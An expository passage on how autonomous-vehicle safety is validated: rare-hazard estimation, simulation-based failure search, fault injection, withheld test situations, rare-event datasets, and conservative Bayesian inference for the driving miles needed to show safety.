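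The Good-Turing estimate distinguishes between the two cars. In the first car's record, only one or two kinds of surprise are likely to appear exactly once, which gives roughly a 5 percent chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. In the second car's record, nearly all 30 appear once, so the chance is close to 100 percent. A company that keeps finding new kinds of dangerous surprises should therefore expect little benefit from repairing them one by one.

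One Waymo incident would have been hard to put on any list of situations beforehand. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a routing error that sent a car not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touches its car, so it would probably leave this one out. The rule is fair because police data on human drivers has the same limit.

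Koopman's argument is weaker if one response can deal with many hazards. A rule to slow down whenever something blocks the view might cover 2,000 of the second car's 10,000 kinds of hazard, which would remove 20 percent of its risk at once. Waymo argues that its cars now meet so many difficult situations that its crash rate would be higher if they handled them badly. This argument is convincing for situations that come up every week, but not for hazards too rare to affect the rate.

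### Searching for failures in simulation

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so testers make dangerous situations more common in the simulation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a car to behave dangerously when a crash was possible and normally the rest of the time. They tested a real car on a track with virtual traffic around it, and reported that the method evaluates a car 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary driving does.

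The method corrects for the simulation's unnatural danger by weighting each crash. If a driver cuts in sharply once in a million opportunities on real roads and once in a hundred in the simulation, each resulting crash counts as 1/10,000 of a crash. The weights can recover the natural crash rate, but only for behaviour the traffic model contains.

The same limit applies to more general methods. In *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023) simulate a program and its surroundings many times and measure how far a disturbance changes the results. They use "unpredictable" to mean random, so someone still has to specify the probabilities beforehand.

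A failure in simulation may not happen in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) by repeating selected simulated tests with a real car on a track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3 percent of those that were safe in simulation were safe on the track.

The second figure is less reassuring than it seems. If 20 of 1,000 simulated tests are unsafe, these rates imply about 13 real failures among those 20 and 65 among the 980 that looked safe. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the track tests were few and not a random sample of traffic. But it shows why a simulator is more useful for finding failures than for showing that there are none.

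Simulation can also replay real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence about the mistakes people make, but archives of human accidents don't include crashes that only a machine would cause, such as the one after the routing error.

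### Injected faults, withheld situations and collected rarities

*Fault injection* means deliberately corrupting part of a system to test how it responds. In *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha and colleagues (2019) injected faults into driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. Most corrupted values do no harm, because the next measurement corrects them a fraction of a second later. Their program, DriveFI, therefore learned to predict which fault at which moment would leave the car too little room to stop. It found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

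The result also shows that random tests can mislead. The software would have seemed robust after weeks without a failure, even though hundreds of dangerous combinations of fault and moment existed. Fault injection can reveal the effect of a fault without reproducing its cause. But the tester must still choose which values to corrupt, and corrupting a value cannot represent a missing rule about floods.

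*Withholding* imitates ignorance more directly: the tester removes a whole type of situation from the training data and then tests the system on it. Cofer's group, for example, trained a taxiing network on morning pictures and tested it in the afternoon. An early example comes from *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a widely used driving simulator. A network that had learned to drive by imitation completed 83 percent of its trips through traffic in the town and weather it had trained on. It completed 82 percent in new weather but only 38 percent in a new town.

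Driving networks have improved greatly since then, so the percentages are a poor guide to current cars, but the contrast between them still shows that the result depends on which situations the tester withholds. A tester who had withheld only the weather would have concluded that the network coped well with novelty. Averaging over several withheld types gives a reasonable estimate of performance on the next type only if it resembles them, and the tester picked them from situations that were already known.

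Companies can also collect rare events from their own recordings. *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's dataset for networks that turn camera images directly into a driving path, contains 4,021 recorded segments totaling about 12 hours. Each segment shows a situation that makes up less than 0.03 percent of everyday driving. Random sampling would require at least 40,000 hours of recordings to find 12 hours of any one such situation. Human raters scored possible paths for the car, so a network can get credit for a good choice that differs from the recorded one.

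This makes rare events easy to test, but the recorded pictures do not change in response to the network's steering. After a small steering error, the next picture still shows the view from the original path, so the test cannot show whether errors would grow in a closed loop. The collection also contains only events that a Waymo car has encountered and that a person or search program recognised as unusual.

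### Adding a proof to the mileage

All these tests produce evidence before a car has driven the 275 million miles, but the RAND formula does not account for it. In an online discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who reworked the calculation with colleagues objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The group therefore asks how much the driving adds to that confidence.

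*Conservative Bayesian inference* addresses this without requiring a complete set of prior beliefs. The engineer states only one belief, such as a confidence θ that the death rate is at most some low value ε. Many complete sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Let p be the rate that the car must not exceed. In the worst case, a safe car is only just as safe as claimed, with a rate of ε, and an unsafe car is only just too dangerous, with a rate barely above p. These two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart by driving. After n miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives

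odds that the car meets the target = θ/(1 − θ) · e^((p − ε)n)

For 95 percent confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. Take the human rate as p and a tenth of it as ε:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence greatly reduces the driving required, while weak evidence leads to a stricter requirement than RAND's. The margin between ε and p matters as much as θ. If the engineer is 90 percent sure only that the car is no worse than a human driver, ε equals p, the exponent is zero, and no amount of safe driving raises the guaranteed confidence. If someone dies, the engineer must also state a lower bound on the fatality rate. Without one, the worst case includes a perfectly safe car, which the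 death has ruled out.

After a software update, the method lets old mileage count toward the prior confidence in the new version. It still assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same while the new miles accumulate. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends checking claims under such ideal conditions, because a claim that fails even then is clearly too optimistic.

A stability certificate is a proof, but as prior evidence for a robotaxi it contributes very little. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that steering and braking control will not push the death rate above its goal, but only 10 percent sure about everything else, including perception, planning and unknown situations. If the two are independent, their overall confidence is 9 percent, and they need 536 million miles. A certificate that raises their confidence in steering and braking control to 99 percent raises overall confidence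 to 9.9 percent and reduces the requirement by 11 million miles, or 2 percent, to 525 million.

A certificate is more valuable where loss of control is the main danger. For example, a balancing machine in a fenced hall might be required to fail at most once in 1,000 hours. Its engineers are only 50 percent sure about the controller but 99 percent sure about all other hazards. With ε again a tenth of the target, they need about 3,300 hours without a failure. If a certificate raises their confidence in the controller to 92 percent, they need about 690.

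They cannot read the 92 percent off the proof, because that figure also has to account for the chance that the verification program contains an error, like the one that skipped 47 percent of the states in an aircraft model, and the chance that the model does not match the machine. The certificate also gives no failure rate. A proof for pushes up to a certain strength supports a claim of one failure in 10,000 hours only if stronger pushes are at least that rare, or if the machine usually survives them, and someone has to measure that separately. For the robotaxi, someone would have to measure how often the road presents something outside the assumptions, which is what the 275 million miles were meant to reveal.
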